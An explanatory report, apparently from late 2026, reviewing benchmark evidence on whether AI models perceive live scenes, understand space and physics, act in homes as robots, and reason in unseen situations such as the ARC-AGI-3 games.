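Two models working together could count as the "one system" of premise 1, since the brain also has specialised parts and we still count a person as one system. If the product is the system, GPT-Live and Astra together can process speech and images, and reason. But the connection between them is limited. OpenAI describes the background model as a "text model", and its sample code passes on the conversation as text. If a caller says "great" in a despairing voice, GPT-Live may detect the despair, but Astra, which does the reasoning, probably receives only the word. The comparison with the brain tends to hide this loss of information.

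### How well do they hold a conversation?

Full-duplex systems are good at stopping but much worse at deciding when to start talking. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them on eight things that people do in conversation, using 4,691 short cases. More than half came from recordings of real conversations, meetings, interviews and customer-service calls. The test scored whether a model did the right thing at the right moment and, if so, whether its later behaviour fitted. The table gives the range for the four commercial systems tested: GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime.

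| What the situation calls for | Did it at the right moment | Then followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the user interrupts | 100% | 97–100% |
| Wait while the user pauses | 89–100% | 74–96% |
| Resume after an interruption | 78–97% | 79–90% |
| Ignore speech meant for someone else | 69–99% | 74–81% |
| Keep talking through a brief remark | 57–73% | 39–57% |
| Start a reply on time | 28–41% | 79–83% |
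| Give a short "mhmm" | 0–4% | Too few cases |
| Interrupt when there is good reason | 0–9% | Too few cases |

The bottom two rows matter most for the claim that these systems perceive a live scene as people do. In some cases the user was in danger, at home or while driving, and the system should have interrupted. The commercial systems almost never did. Moshi, an open model, interrupted in 67.5% of cases, but none of its interruptions did what the situation required. The systems also had trouble changing a reply midway. When the user's remark meant that the model should continue more briefly, the models that kept talking became suitably brief only 4.5% of the time, on average across all models tested.

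Training probably explains some of this. Raon-SpeechChat, an open model trained specifically to give short acknowledgements, gave them in 31% of cases, far more than any commercial system. The test also left out GPT-Live and used a Gemini model that Google now calls "legacy", so the newest systems may do better.

A second test, *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does include GPT-Live. It played the same 221 items of synthetic speech to each of seven systems. GPT-Live had the best timing score, 86%, against 77% for Gemini Live and 70% for GPT-Realtime. But its replies took about a second and a half to travel from OpenAI's server to the testers' computer, and this delay raised its score. When measured by the server's clock, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of 30 pauses in the middle of a user's sentence, and its timing score fell to 56%. The score fell partly because the test is strict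 and fails any reply that starts more than 50 milliseconds before the user finishes. At least half the changes of speaker in the human conversations mentioned above would also fail. Speaking in nearly every pause is harder to excuse, although GPT-Live's instructions mentioned correcting grammar on request, which may have made it more likely to interrupt.

On spoken tasks such as logic puzzles and counting down to an agreed word, the commercial systems passed 34 to 36 of 50 items, and the open full-duplex systems passed 3 to 9. An old-style cascade using a small language model from 2024 passed 38. Its lead is too small to mean much, and it had the advantage of getting each of the user's turns complete, but it started talking in every pause. In this test at least, listening while speaking improved the timing of the conversation more than the quality of the answers.

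He and colleagues also held conversations of more than twenty turns and included questions with no good answer, such as which shop to visit when the user had never named one. The commercial systems passed 67% to 88% of all the conversation checks, and the open full-duplex models passed 14% to 35%. Gemini Live scored highest, but the judge was another Gemini model, so the result calls for some caution. All seven systems adjusted their voices poorly. They replied more quietly to only 2 of 35 whispered requests, though Gemini Live usually whispered when asked to.

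*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems on recordings of real people who hesitated and corrected themselves while asking for jobs that required several software tools in a row. GPT-Realtime did best, completing 60% of the tasks. The fastest system, Gemini Live 3.1, took 4.25 seconds but failed to take its turn in 22% of cases. A cascade always replied but took about ten seconds. Since those results in April, OpenAI has reported that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a related test of pauses, turns and interruptions.

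None of these three tests has a human baseline. Twenty people checked the labels on a tenth of the *DuplexAct* cases, but they did not take the test themselves. Ordinary people would surely do well at stopping when interrupted, but most might fail one of He and colleagues' tasks, which required a system to start correcting a grammatical mistake within 300 milliseconds of hearing it. Every system failed all ten attempts. The three tests also concentrate on speech, so they provide little evidence of whether a system would recognise a failing engine or a wrong note.

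### Live video

Video does have a human baseline, and the open models tested score far below it. In OVO-Bench, a video stops at various points and the system answers questions about what is happening now or what happened earlier. For some questions, it must wait for something further to happen before it can answer. In results that *Response-G1* (2026) reproduces, people scored 92.8% overall and TimeChat-Online, an open model, scored 45.6%. The model did best on questions about the present, at 58.6%, and worst on those that required waiting, at 36.4%, compared with 92.9% for people. TimeChat-Online is a small model from 2025, so the best systems of late 2026 may be much closer to people.

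Even a high score on the older tests could be misleading, because many of them do some of the model's work for it. *OmniPro* (2026) describes one in which the testing software asks the model every second whether it is time to respond, and stops at the first yes. A person watching a pan of milk has to notice without prompting that it is about to boil over. The tests of this kind that *OmniPro* reviewed also left out sounds other than speech, such as the hiss of milk on a stove.

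Newer tests are stricter. A second benchmark named *InteractionBench* (2026), unrelated to He and colleagues' work, scores a response's content and timing together and requires silence when nothing calls for a response, so a system can't do well by commenting constantly. *SVUBench* (2026), published in November, still lists three open problems in live video: tracking events as they develop, choosing when to respond, and managing the record of past events. Astra could take such a test only if a harness sent it the frames as still images, and any time it spent reasoning would delay its response while the scene changed.

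## How well do these models understand space and the physical world?

Perceiving a live scene takes more than reacting at the right moment. Someone watching a kitchen also has to know what is in it, work out what a person at the sink can see, and expect a cup to fall if an elbow pushes it off the table. Cleaning up afterwards takes a fourth ability, control of a body. Researchers test these abilities separately, and the results differ widely. The best models of late 2026 describe scenes well and nearly match people on one test of working out layouts. Nobody has shown that they predict physical events as reliably as people do. In a recent trial in unfamiliar homes, robots failed at 44% of their attempts.

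### Describing a scene

SPACE, a set of tests that Apple researchers adapted from psychology, includes a simple test of whether a model can locate objects. The model sees a grid of small pictures and has to pick the list of rows and columns where a particular object appears. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues reported in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) that people answered 95% of these questions correctly and the best model 90.5%, so this task was close to solved two years ago.

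Newer models also do well at the basics. *Anvil* (2026) lists a score of 92% for Gemini 3 Pro on CV-Bench, which includes counting objects. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), which compares models on 500 questions about 20 scenes, Astra correctly answered 93% of the questions about relative position and 98% of those about height, but only 27% of those about distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than a year older, scored slightly higher overall, by 12 questions.

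VSI-Bench tests measurement more thoroughly, with over 5,000 questions about videos of real rooms. According to *WorldMind* (2026), the questions involve counting objects, estimating distances and room sizes, and planning routes. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) ranked GPT-5 at or near the top, and suggested that it benefited from knowing how big things usually are. People also use this knowledge, which helps in estimating the height of a door, usually about two metres, but not the distance between a particular chair and a particular table. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when they asked models for physical quantities, the answers often sounded plausible but depended more on remembered facts than on the video.

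*Thinking in Space* (2024) reported a large gap between models and people on VSI-Bench when the test was new. The newest result, 72.3 out of 100 in *SpatialMind* (2026), comes from a small model built for spatial questions. Astra and its rivals appear to have no published scores on the test, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

### Working out the layout

MindCube is a benchmark of questions about things that the current photograph doesn't show. In one item, several photographs show a brick-patterned column from different sides, and the question is whether, from the viewpoint of the second photograph, a blue trash can is behind the column. The model has to look for the trash can in the other photographs and work out where it would be from that viewpoint. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that five people each answered all the questions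 in a 1,050-question version, MindCube-Tiny, and averaged 94.6%. Guessing gives about 32%.

In 2025 GPT-5 scored far below people. It got 47.6% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, while *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) cites tests in which it got 59.7%. The two scores may differ because the prompts or settings did. *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Tencent's Hy4, and found that most of the gap had closed by November 2026. The table compares these three models' results with the lower of GPT-5's two scores.

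| How the photographs were taken | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By turning on the spot | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| From the front and sides, so that some objects hide others | 41.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| From several sides of a central object, each with something different behind it | 34.2% | 78.3% | 89.8% |
| All questions | 47.6% | 84.2% | 90.6% |

GPT-5 could already handle a camera that turned in place, so nearly all the progress has been in the two harder types. Hy4 now scores within four points of people. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 83.9%, ran at a low effort setting and might do better with more reasoning. Stored notes can also help. In *SpatialBrain* (2026), a harness that built up experience from earlier tasks, without seeing the correct answers, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's MindCube score by 20 points.

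The models do less well on other tests. On ViewSpatial, which also requires models to adopt another viewpoint, the six general models that Fu and colleagues tested all scored between 54.8% and 57.9%, even though their MindCube scores ranged from 67.9% to 90.6%. The ViewSpatial scores could be so close because the models share a weakness, or because many of the questions are ambiguous. A human score would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

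In one of SPACE's harder tasks, the model watches a video of a walk with detours through a simulated building, then has to find a shortcut to the same goal. GPT-4o scored 6.4% on this in 2024, on a scale that penalises both failures and unnecessary steps. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025 on a subset of easier tasks involving shapes and small arrangements of objects, compared with 88.9% for people. Nobody seems to have published a SPACE score for the models of late 2026.

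Even a high MindCube score doesn't prove that a model combines the photographs into one scene. Fu and colleagues examined small open models with probes, simple programs that learn to read particular information from a network's internal numbers. A probe of a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 recovered the 3D positions of 61% of the points in the first photograph, but only 11% of the points in the others when it had to place them in the same space. Reinforcement learning on spatial questions raised the model's MindCube score from 46% to 77%, but raised the share of points recovered from the other photographs only to 16%. Consistent with this, when asked how the camera had moved between two photographs, the model was right 57% of the time, and every error put the camera on the opposite side.

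So a model can improve greatly on the test without learning much about how the views fit together. Nobody outside the companies can probe Astra or Claude in this way, and larger models may well do better. The same researchers showed that the problem can be fixed by training the small model to represent the whole scene and to update that representation whenever its reasoning moved to a new viewpoint. The probe then recovered 65% of the points from the other photographs, and the model scored 88% on MindCube, ahead of Astra.

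### Is the problem seeing or reasoning?

In 2025, the evidence seemed to show that models had more trouble seeing visual puzzles than reasoning about them. Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott reported that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions of the puzzles than when given the images. With descriptions, they beat most people. Enlarging a grid puzzle without changing its logic also made models do worse. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that the remaining bottleneck was probably perception, because both versions required the same reasoning.

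However, writing a description of a picture solves part of the puzzle, because whoever writes "a striped triangle inside a circle" has already decided that the stripes and the shapes matter. SPACE is a fairer comparison because many of its text versions are grids of characters, so the model still has to work out the arrangement. In one task, the model has to give the direction of an apple as seen by someone standing next to a bat and facing a book. GPT-4o got 26.5% right with pictures, barely better than guessing, and 55.5% with text. People scored 80% with pictures and 75% with text, so the text version wasn't easier for them.

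The average gap between text and pictures was also large across SPACE's smaller-scale tasks. The two best models scored about 65% with text and 40% to 44% with pictures, though Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that some text versions are simpler, such as one that replaces 3D shapes with flat ones. But models still did poorly on some tasks with text. GPT-4o escaped from 10% of mazes as pictures and 22% as text, though both versions showed the whole maze. Perception can't be the only problem, since GPT-4o failed most of the mazes even when it didn't have to interpret an image.

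Newer evidence suggests that more of the errors come from reasoning, at least for ordinary scenes. Fu and colleagues probed small models on questions about a single image. Software that rotated the scene to the new viewpoint could use the models' internal numbers to work out the correct relation between two objects 95% of the time. But when the researchers probed those numbers for the relation as seen from the new viewpoint, they found the correct one only 33% to 47% of the time. The models had perceived the objects but hadn't worked out how they would be arranged from the new viewpoint. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025) likewise found models competent at basic perception but weak at multi-view reasoning and spatial imagination. These findings needn't conflict with the earlier ones, because a photograph of a sofa is much closer to a model's training data than an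 abstract puzzle.

No one has directly repeated the text-and-image comparison on the newest models. The closest study is *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), which tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in a simulation where the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always responded well to the written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulation. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so that rate is a poor guide to normal use, and controlling a robot adds difficulties beyond seeing. Still, the results suggest that a model's good answers about a described room are poor evidence that it would understand a real one.

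### Predicting what happens next

A world model predicts or generates future scenes, so a robot could use one to try out an action in simulation before doing it. Some world models generate the future as video, pixel by pixel. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, predict only an encoded summary of the next moments, because details like the exact position of every leaf on a tree rarely matter. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that the second approach works well for planning when the model also accounts for the actions it could perform.

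*PhiZero* (2026) describes a design that combines the two. Software first compresses four seconds of video into 256 symbols that represent changes, such as a cup tipping over, and largely omit appearance. The model learns to predict these symbols from the opening frame and a short caption, much as a language model predicts words. A separate component then turns the predicted symbols into video. The same symbols can describe a human hand or a robot's hand closing, so the model can apply a movement from one to the other.

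IntPhys 2 tests whether these models understand the physical world, using a method that psychologists developed for infants. Babies tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, so looking time indicates what they expect. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path towards a brick obstacle. If it rolls straight through the brick, the video shows an impossible event. Without the brick, the same movement is normal, and a sudden change of direction would be impossible. A model therefore can't succeed just by learning that one path looks odd. Other scenes test whether objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape and move without jumps.

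*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses videos to test models' grasp of physics. People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly, by majority vote of three raters. Guessing gives 50%, and the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, while V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%. An earlier V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which used much simpler scenes, but scored only 53.8% on the new one. Its apparent grasp of physics did not carry over to scenes with realistic lighting, hidden objects and a moving camera.

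Specialised video models have hardly improved since then. In July 2026 *PhiZero* reported a score of 56.3%, based on which of two videos the model rated more likely. Researchers can also train a probe to detect impossible events from a model's internal activity, and with such probes *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) obtained about 55% to 68%. In November, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reported that probes on a large version of V-JEPA 2 told possible from impossible events only 58% of the time, but identified the videos' appearance 98% of the time.

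None of these results covers the leading general models of late 2026. PhiZero's comparison used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and Astra doesn't accept video. MindCube scores rose so much in about a year that today's best models may also do better than chance on IntPhys 2, but nobody has shown that they do.

The way researchers measure a model's "surprise" is also open to doubt. They usually measure how far the model's prediction was from what happened next, and assume that a physically impossible event will produce a larger error. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested this assumption with films in which an object vanishes from a closed hand. V-JEPA 2's errors rose and fell with the amount of movement and never matched the moment that people found surprising, which suggests that a large error can simply reflect a lot of movement.

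Video-generating models have similar problems. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measured whether 1,280 generated videos obeyed physical laws in mechanics and several other areas of physics. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. This is a fairer measure than asking whether a video looks convincing, since a convincing wave can still break in the wrong way. The score isn't directly comparable with IntPhys 2 results, because generating a physically correct video is a different task from recognising an impossible one.

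### Acting in a real place

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and output movements. After each small movement, the robot sends new images and the model chooses the next movement. A slight error in the grip can spoil the next step, so mistakes can accumulate in a way they don't when a model answers a question about a photograph.

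The most informative recent trial is by Figure, a Californian robotics company. Figure rented 30 homes in the Bay Area, its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote in September 2026, and its robots worked there without any new training. They tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. When Figure left out the first stage of training, which used a large collection of recorded human behaviour, the same robots succeeded only 9% of the time.

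These are the company's own figures, but 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that no single test task made up more than 1.9% of the material in that first stage. The result is an advance because earlier household robots often needed data from the home where they would work. Figure's previous model needed such data, and the new one matched its success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much data for adapting to the tasks.

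Figure's result is still far below what people can do. Figure reported no human baseline, but a healthy adult would surely finish nearly all of these jobs. If each success were independent, a robot with three jobs would complete all of them only about 18% of the time. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco firm that already offers home cleaning by humanoid robots. The service shows that a company is willing to try, which is much weaker evidence than a success rate.

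General models may be better at controlling robots than expected. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which Astra beat the best specialised vision-language-action models at handling objects, even though its developers didn't build it specifically for robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' own results with Claude suggest that this doesn't make Astra competent at housework, but the two studies do mean that some of what a model learns from text and images helps it to act.

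### Does general intelligence need a body?

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, thinks that adding more kinds of data to a model is the wrong approach. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in June 2025, he argues that a general system must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, and that many of these can't be turned into symbols. Two people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, because the list of moves determines the whole position, but they can't sweep a floor that way. A language model might learn from how people use words that "the fridge is in the apple" is a bad sentence, without understanding size.

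Spiegel argues that adding images and actions doesn't solve this, because developers usually build a separate component for each kind of data and then join them. Important details remain in the separate components, so a model may use different information to describe a cup than to pick one up. He would prefer a system with a single way of perceiving and a single way of acting that learns by interacting with its surroundings. Tan and Jaiswal, in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, go further and argue that a body is needed both to achieve AGI and to demonstrate it convincingly.

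The usual reply is that physical skill isn't part of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues leave it out of their levels of AGI, and movement isn't among the ten mental abilities in the definition that Khoja and Hiscott use. This is a good reply to the claim that AGI must be able to untie knots, because a person who becomes paralysed can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen but is no less intelligent than before.

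The reply doesn't excuse failures of spatial understanding, because judging a distance or noticing that a ball has passed through a brick doesn't require hands. Khoja and Hiscott themselves count IntPhys 2 as a test of visual processing. The reply also doesn't answer Spiegel's claim about learning, since the paralysed person may have learned about cups and knots by handling them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that in animals, including people, spatial understanding normally comes before more advanced thinking, and that it may develop less well without experience of moving around.

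The evidence on learning is mostly against the strong version of Spiegel's view. Models went from answering about half of MindCube's questions correctly to answering between 84% and 91% correctly without acquiring bodies, and Fu and colleagues taught a small model to combine views from images alone. Astra's success at handling objects is even harder to reconcile with Spiegel's prediction that the multimodal approach was "sure to fail in the near term". Figure's trial is more ambiguous. Its robots improved mainly because they learned from recordings of people's physical actions, so physical experience evidently matters, but robots can learn from the experience of others.

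The strongest evidence for Spiegel's view comes from physical prediction. Video models have been trained on far more footage than any infant has seen, yet they do little better than chance on events that young children begin to understand. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) concludes that visual data may not be enough. That may be right, but today's failures could also come from how these models learn from video, and a strong IntPhys 2 score from a model without a body would be strong evidence against the paper's conclusion.

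Spiegel also argues that models learn from concepts people have already developed and written down, so they may copy those concepts without gaining the ability to form new ones from a few examples. This objection has little to do with bodies, so researchers can test it without a robot, by giving a model a situation in which the familiar concepts don't help.

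## Can they reason in situations they have never seen?

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 put a model in a situation it has never seen, because they come without instructions and a first-time player can't have read about them. In March 2026 the best AI models scored under 1% on these games, though ordinary people can learn many of them in minutes. In November one model scored 100%, but only with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning.

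### How models learn to reason

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training them on more text with more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, traces another approach to the 2022 discovery that models reason better if they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first models to show that this approach could work on unfamiliar puzzles.

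Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as equations or programs that must pass a set of tests, so nobody has to write out the correct working. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an equation, each with its own working, and two reach the right answer. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the working in those two attempts more likely and the working in the other six less likely. Over a very large number of problems, habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often.

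The other half of the method is to use more computation when answering. A model can produce thousands of intermediate tokens, or work in what *ARC Prize 2025* calls a refinement loop. In such a loop, the model might write a program to solve a puzzle, test it on the examples provided, and revise it until it works.

According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, this kind of reasoning succeeds only in fields the model already knows well and where software can check the answers exactly. People can reason about things they know almost nothing about. If the paper is right, a model's success at mathematics or programming is weak evidence of how it would handle something new.

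### Why the earlier puzzles were no longer enough

The first two ARC tests use still pictures. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and about five minutes in ARC-AGI-2 (2025), whose typical puzzle combines several rules.

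In December 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, 2025). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize, *Results*).

Some of that progress may come from familiarity. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colour code ARC puzzles use. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, so that the hidden ones, though individually new, no longer required much adaptation.

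### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In one of the games, cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen. The player has to discover all of this by trying things. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with at least six levels that build on one another. The player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the games depend only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

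The games test four abilities:

- **Exploration:** finding out what each action does, such as which key turns the container.
- **Modelling:** turning these observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** working out what counts as winning, such as matching the pattern in the corner.
- **Planning and execution:** choosing a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

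The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 hidden. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models over the internet, and half are for a competition in which systems run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so training a model on the public games helps less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

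The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is about the group, not a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished every level in 145 of 342 plays of the public games, or 42%. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35.

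The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so the people who got stuck don't count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for an AI's score:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% on a game. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels of a six-level game, needs twice as many actions on the third and gets stuck on the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 18%.

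An online critic, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. The criticism of the human figure is fair, since 100% is the baseline and most of the people tested would have scored less. But harsh scoring can't explain the AI figure. In official tests, a run ends when the AI has used five times the human median on a level. An AI that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4%, so a score below 1% means the models failed to finish most levels.

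### From under 1% to 100%

The scores below are for the hidden games used with commercial models. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter uses the model developer's own tools for long tasks, which also preserve the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
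|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | See below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results the foundation released on December 4. ARC Prize also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon without naming the harness, but scores that high probably come from the provider adapter.

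Many reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did too. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months. It may not have come in one jump, since Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July, probably in the standard harness.

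Thinking harder about each move helped Astra much less once it could keep its earlier thinking. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider adapter, which let it keep that thinking, it scored 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at the maximum. Oddly, with reasoning switched off in the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2%, about twice its score at low effort.

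Older models could also do well on the public games if people gave them a good procedure. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness scored 99% in July. But the public games are easier, and the harness used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80%, then kept the better result.

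A harness designed around known games may not work on others. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one, built by researchers at Duke University, that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The provider adapter contains only general features for managing long tasks and no strategy for these games, so Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence of general reasoning than a similar score from a harness designed for the test.

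Training on similar games may still explain part of the rise, since developers had about six months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and the release of Astra. The competition provides a partial check because its systems run offline on games that commercial models have never received. Tufa Labs, a research group, won with 72.6%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, in which an open model tried short sequences of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. These entrants built their systems for this test, so their scores are weaker evidence of general intelligence than Astra's, but they show that a system can score high without leaked games.

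### What the earlier models got wrong

Failures from earlier in the year show what had to improve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% in the standard harness. AI tools compared each model's reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. Opus 4.7 identified within six moves of starting cd82 that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never determined that reproducing the pattern required turning the container before dipping it.

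The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player knocks down bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves testing that idea. This is close to what Spiegel's argument implies, which is that a system will apply concepts it has learned from people when the situation requires a new one.

Even finishing a level could reinforce a model's false assumption about the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking. GPT-5.5, by contrast, tended to generate the right idea among many others but never settle on it.

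In the most common failure in these 160 runs, the models saw the change correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, or none. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argued that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. That may be true of some systems, but it doesn't fit this failure.

Astra used the effects it saw, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in cd82. It invented a notation for its notes to record a game's objects and rules and the moves it planned. In one game, "rotate=(49,18)" meant that clicking that cell would rotate something. In another, a short line showed the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In a third harness, where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols in a maze game. It also wrote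 a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

The notation uses familiar parts, such as coordinates and equals signs, so it isn't strong evidence that Astra can invent new concepts. The rules Astra wrote down are better evidence, because they were correct for games it had never seen. At least on this test, Spiegel's objection held for the spring models but not for Astra.

### Did Astra learn faster than people?

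With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the median player on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. This surprised the test's makers, who had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, because even an AI that solved a game might need to explore far more than a person. Instead, ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

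The result is more impressive than "better than the median person" suggests, because the baseline includes only people who completed the level. But the comparison favours Astra in two ways. First, only actions count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. People could think between moves too, but they had about 20 minutes per game and nothing to write on. Second, people earned a $5 bonus for each game they finished, however many actions it took, so the sensible approach was often to try things quickly. A fairer comparison would pay people for using few actions and let them take notes. It might well reduce Astra's lead, though probably not enough to show that Astra plays inefficiently.

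People are still much cheaper than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid each tester $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus the bonus. If people finish 42% of games, as they did in the public set, a finished game costs about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. The hidden games are harder, so the gap is probably somewhat smaller.

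ARC Prize also gives a much lower figure for people, 0.067 cents per game, which counts only the electricity that would power a brain. That isn't a fair comparison with Astra's cost, because OpenAI's prices also have to cover chips and staff, and nobody can hire a person for that amount. Costs could also fall quickly. Frieder's system ran for nine hours on a single graphics card.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

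ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow scope and a fixed format. They are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. And they are closed-ended, with a goal that a designer chose and that the player can definitely reach. Real situations are rarely like that. A manager who tries the same approach with two employees may get opposite results, and may never learn whether a different approach would have worked better.

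The games also stay unchanged until the player acts, so an AI can spend ten minutes on a move without losing anything. They were designed this way to test reasoning instead of reflexes, but a perfect score therefore doesn't show whether Astra could reason while the situation was changing, such as when a pan of milk is boiling over.

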